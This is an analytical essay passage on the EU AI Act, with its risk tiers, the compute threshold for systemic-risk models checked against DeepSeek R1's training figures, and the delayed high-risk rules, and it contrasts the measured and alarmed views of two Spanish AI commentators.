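The EU AI Act, a regulation on AI, was adopted in 2024 and applies in stages. In its description, DaSCI assumes that generative AI has made the Act "obsolete" and asks only why. The word may be the programme's or Santana's, but people in European technology circles say it often enough that the claim deserves an answer.

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. The rules for a system were meant to depend on how dangerous its use is. General-purpose models did not fit this approach because they have no single use, so negotiators added separate rules for them before the Act was adopted. The dates in the table come from *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general*, an article by de la Serna (2026) on the news site infoLibre.

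| Category | Examples | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, covert manipulation, some biometric recognition | Banned since February 2025 |
| High risk | Tools that affect access to jobs, credit, public benefits or migration permits | Controls postponed |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots, AI-made or altered content | Duty to inform users since 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, most video games | No new obligations |
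| General-purpose models | The models behind ChatGPT and Gemini | First rules since August 2025 |

The makers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Free open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork. The makers of the largest models, which the Act treats as a possible "systemic risk", must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents, even if the models are open. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

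That threshold is the best evidence for the claim of obsolescence. A common rule of thumb for the calculations in a training run is six times the number of parameters in use, times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

This is about a third of the threshold, and the reinforcement learning added comparatively little. So a model that alarmed Wall Street within months of the Act's adoption fell below the threshold that was supposed to identify the most powerful models. The Commission can change the threshold or add a particular model to that group for other reasons, but it will always be trying to catch up with training methods that need less compute. Critics can also say that a law based on how AI is used doesn't suit a model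 that can both rank CVs and write wedding speeches without its maker knowing about either use.

Ranking last affects a job applicant in the same way whatever kind of model ranked the CVs. An employer who uses a language model for this will be under the same high-risk rules as one who uses a narrow program built for the purpose. Language models have made ranking CVs much cheaper, so in this respect generative AI makes the Act more necessary. The duty to inform people about AI-made content is also aimed at generative systems, but it will mostly affect honest users, since someone who makes a deepfake to defraud a pensioner won't label it.

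"Late" would be a better word than "obsolete", since the high-risk controls, the core of the 2021 proposal, still don't apply more than five years later. The Commission says the delay will reduce the burden on companies and avoid legal uncertainty while experts finish the technical standards. The point about the standards is fair, but postponing the controls shortly before the deadline also creates uncertainty, especially for companies that had got ready on time. Anabel Arias of the Spanish consumer federation CECU told de la Serna that people should lower their expectations anyway, because the Act regulates a technology and doesn't protect rights the way Europe's data protection law does.

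In its description, DaSCI contrasts Europe and its uncertain rules with the United States and China. Fundación Banco Santander, a Spanish bank's foundation, makes a similar comparison in its material for a debate on AI. President Trump signed an order in January 2025 to remove restrictions on AI, while China combines rules for particular sectors with massive state investment. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023 and has required labels on AI-made content since September 2025, yet DeepSeek did very well there. This weakens the argument that regulation explains Europe's position. Money, chips and a large home market probably matter more.

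### A louder warning

Jon Hernández, another Spanish YouTuber who explains AI, has a following similar in size to Santana's and a much more alarmed tone. The day after Santana's lecture in Murcia, the Argentine news site Infobae published Hadad's (2026) interview with Hernández, *Los riesgos de la IA y el futuro del empleo*. In the headline he says that "we are creating a technology that we do not understand". He warned about cyberattacks and the lack of regulation, and explained why he considers this a decisive moment for humanity's future. He said that when he started his channel in 2023, he was already reporting on scientists who thought AI was moving too fast.

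Nothing Santana is on record as saying in Murcia or to Górriz comes close to this. He expects enormous change but talks about it as something people will get used to. Hernández has the stronger case on one point, because researchers can't explain most of what happens inside a large neural network, and people can get used to a machine without understanding it. "Lack of regulation" is less accurate for Europe, where rules exist but the most important ones don't apply yet.

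The questions account for some of the difference. Górriz asked Santana how our natural intelligence was coping. Hadad asked Hernández why leading figures in AI had begun to distance themselves from it and warn about it, which invites a warning in reply. Two weeks earlier, Hernández had told Morales (2026), in *Hay que tener más miedo a perder el empleo por no usar*, that people should be more afraid of losing their job for not using AI than for using it, so he isn't telling them to stay away from it. He advises companies on new technology and directs a master's course in AI, so he has something to sell to people who take that advice. Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for his warnings about the technology itself, because they give cautious companies a reason to wait.
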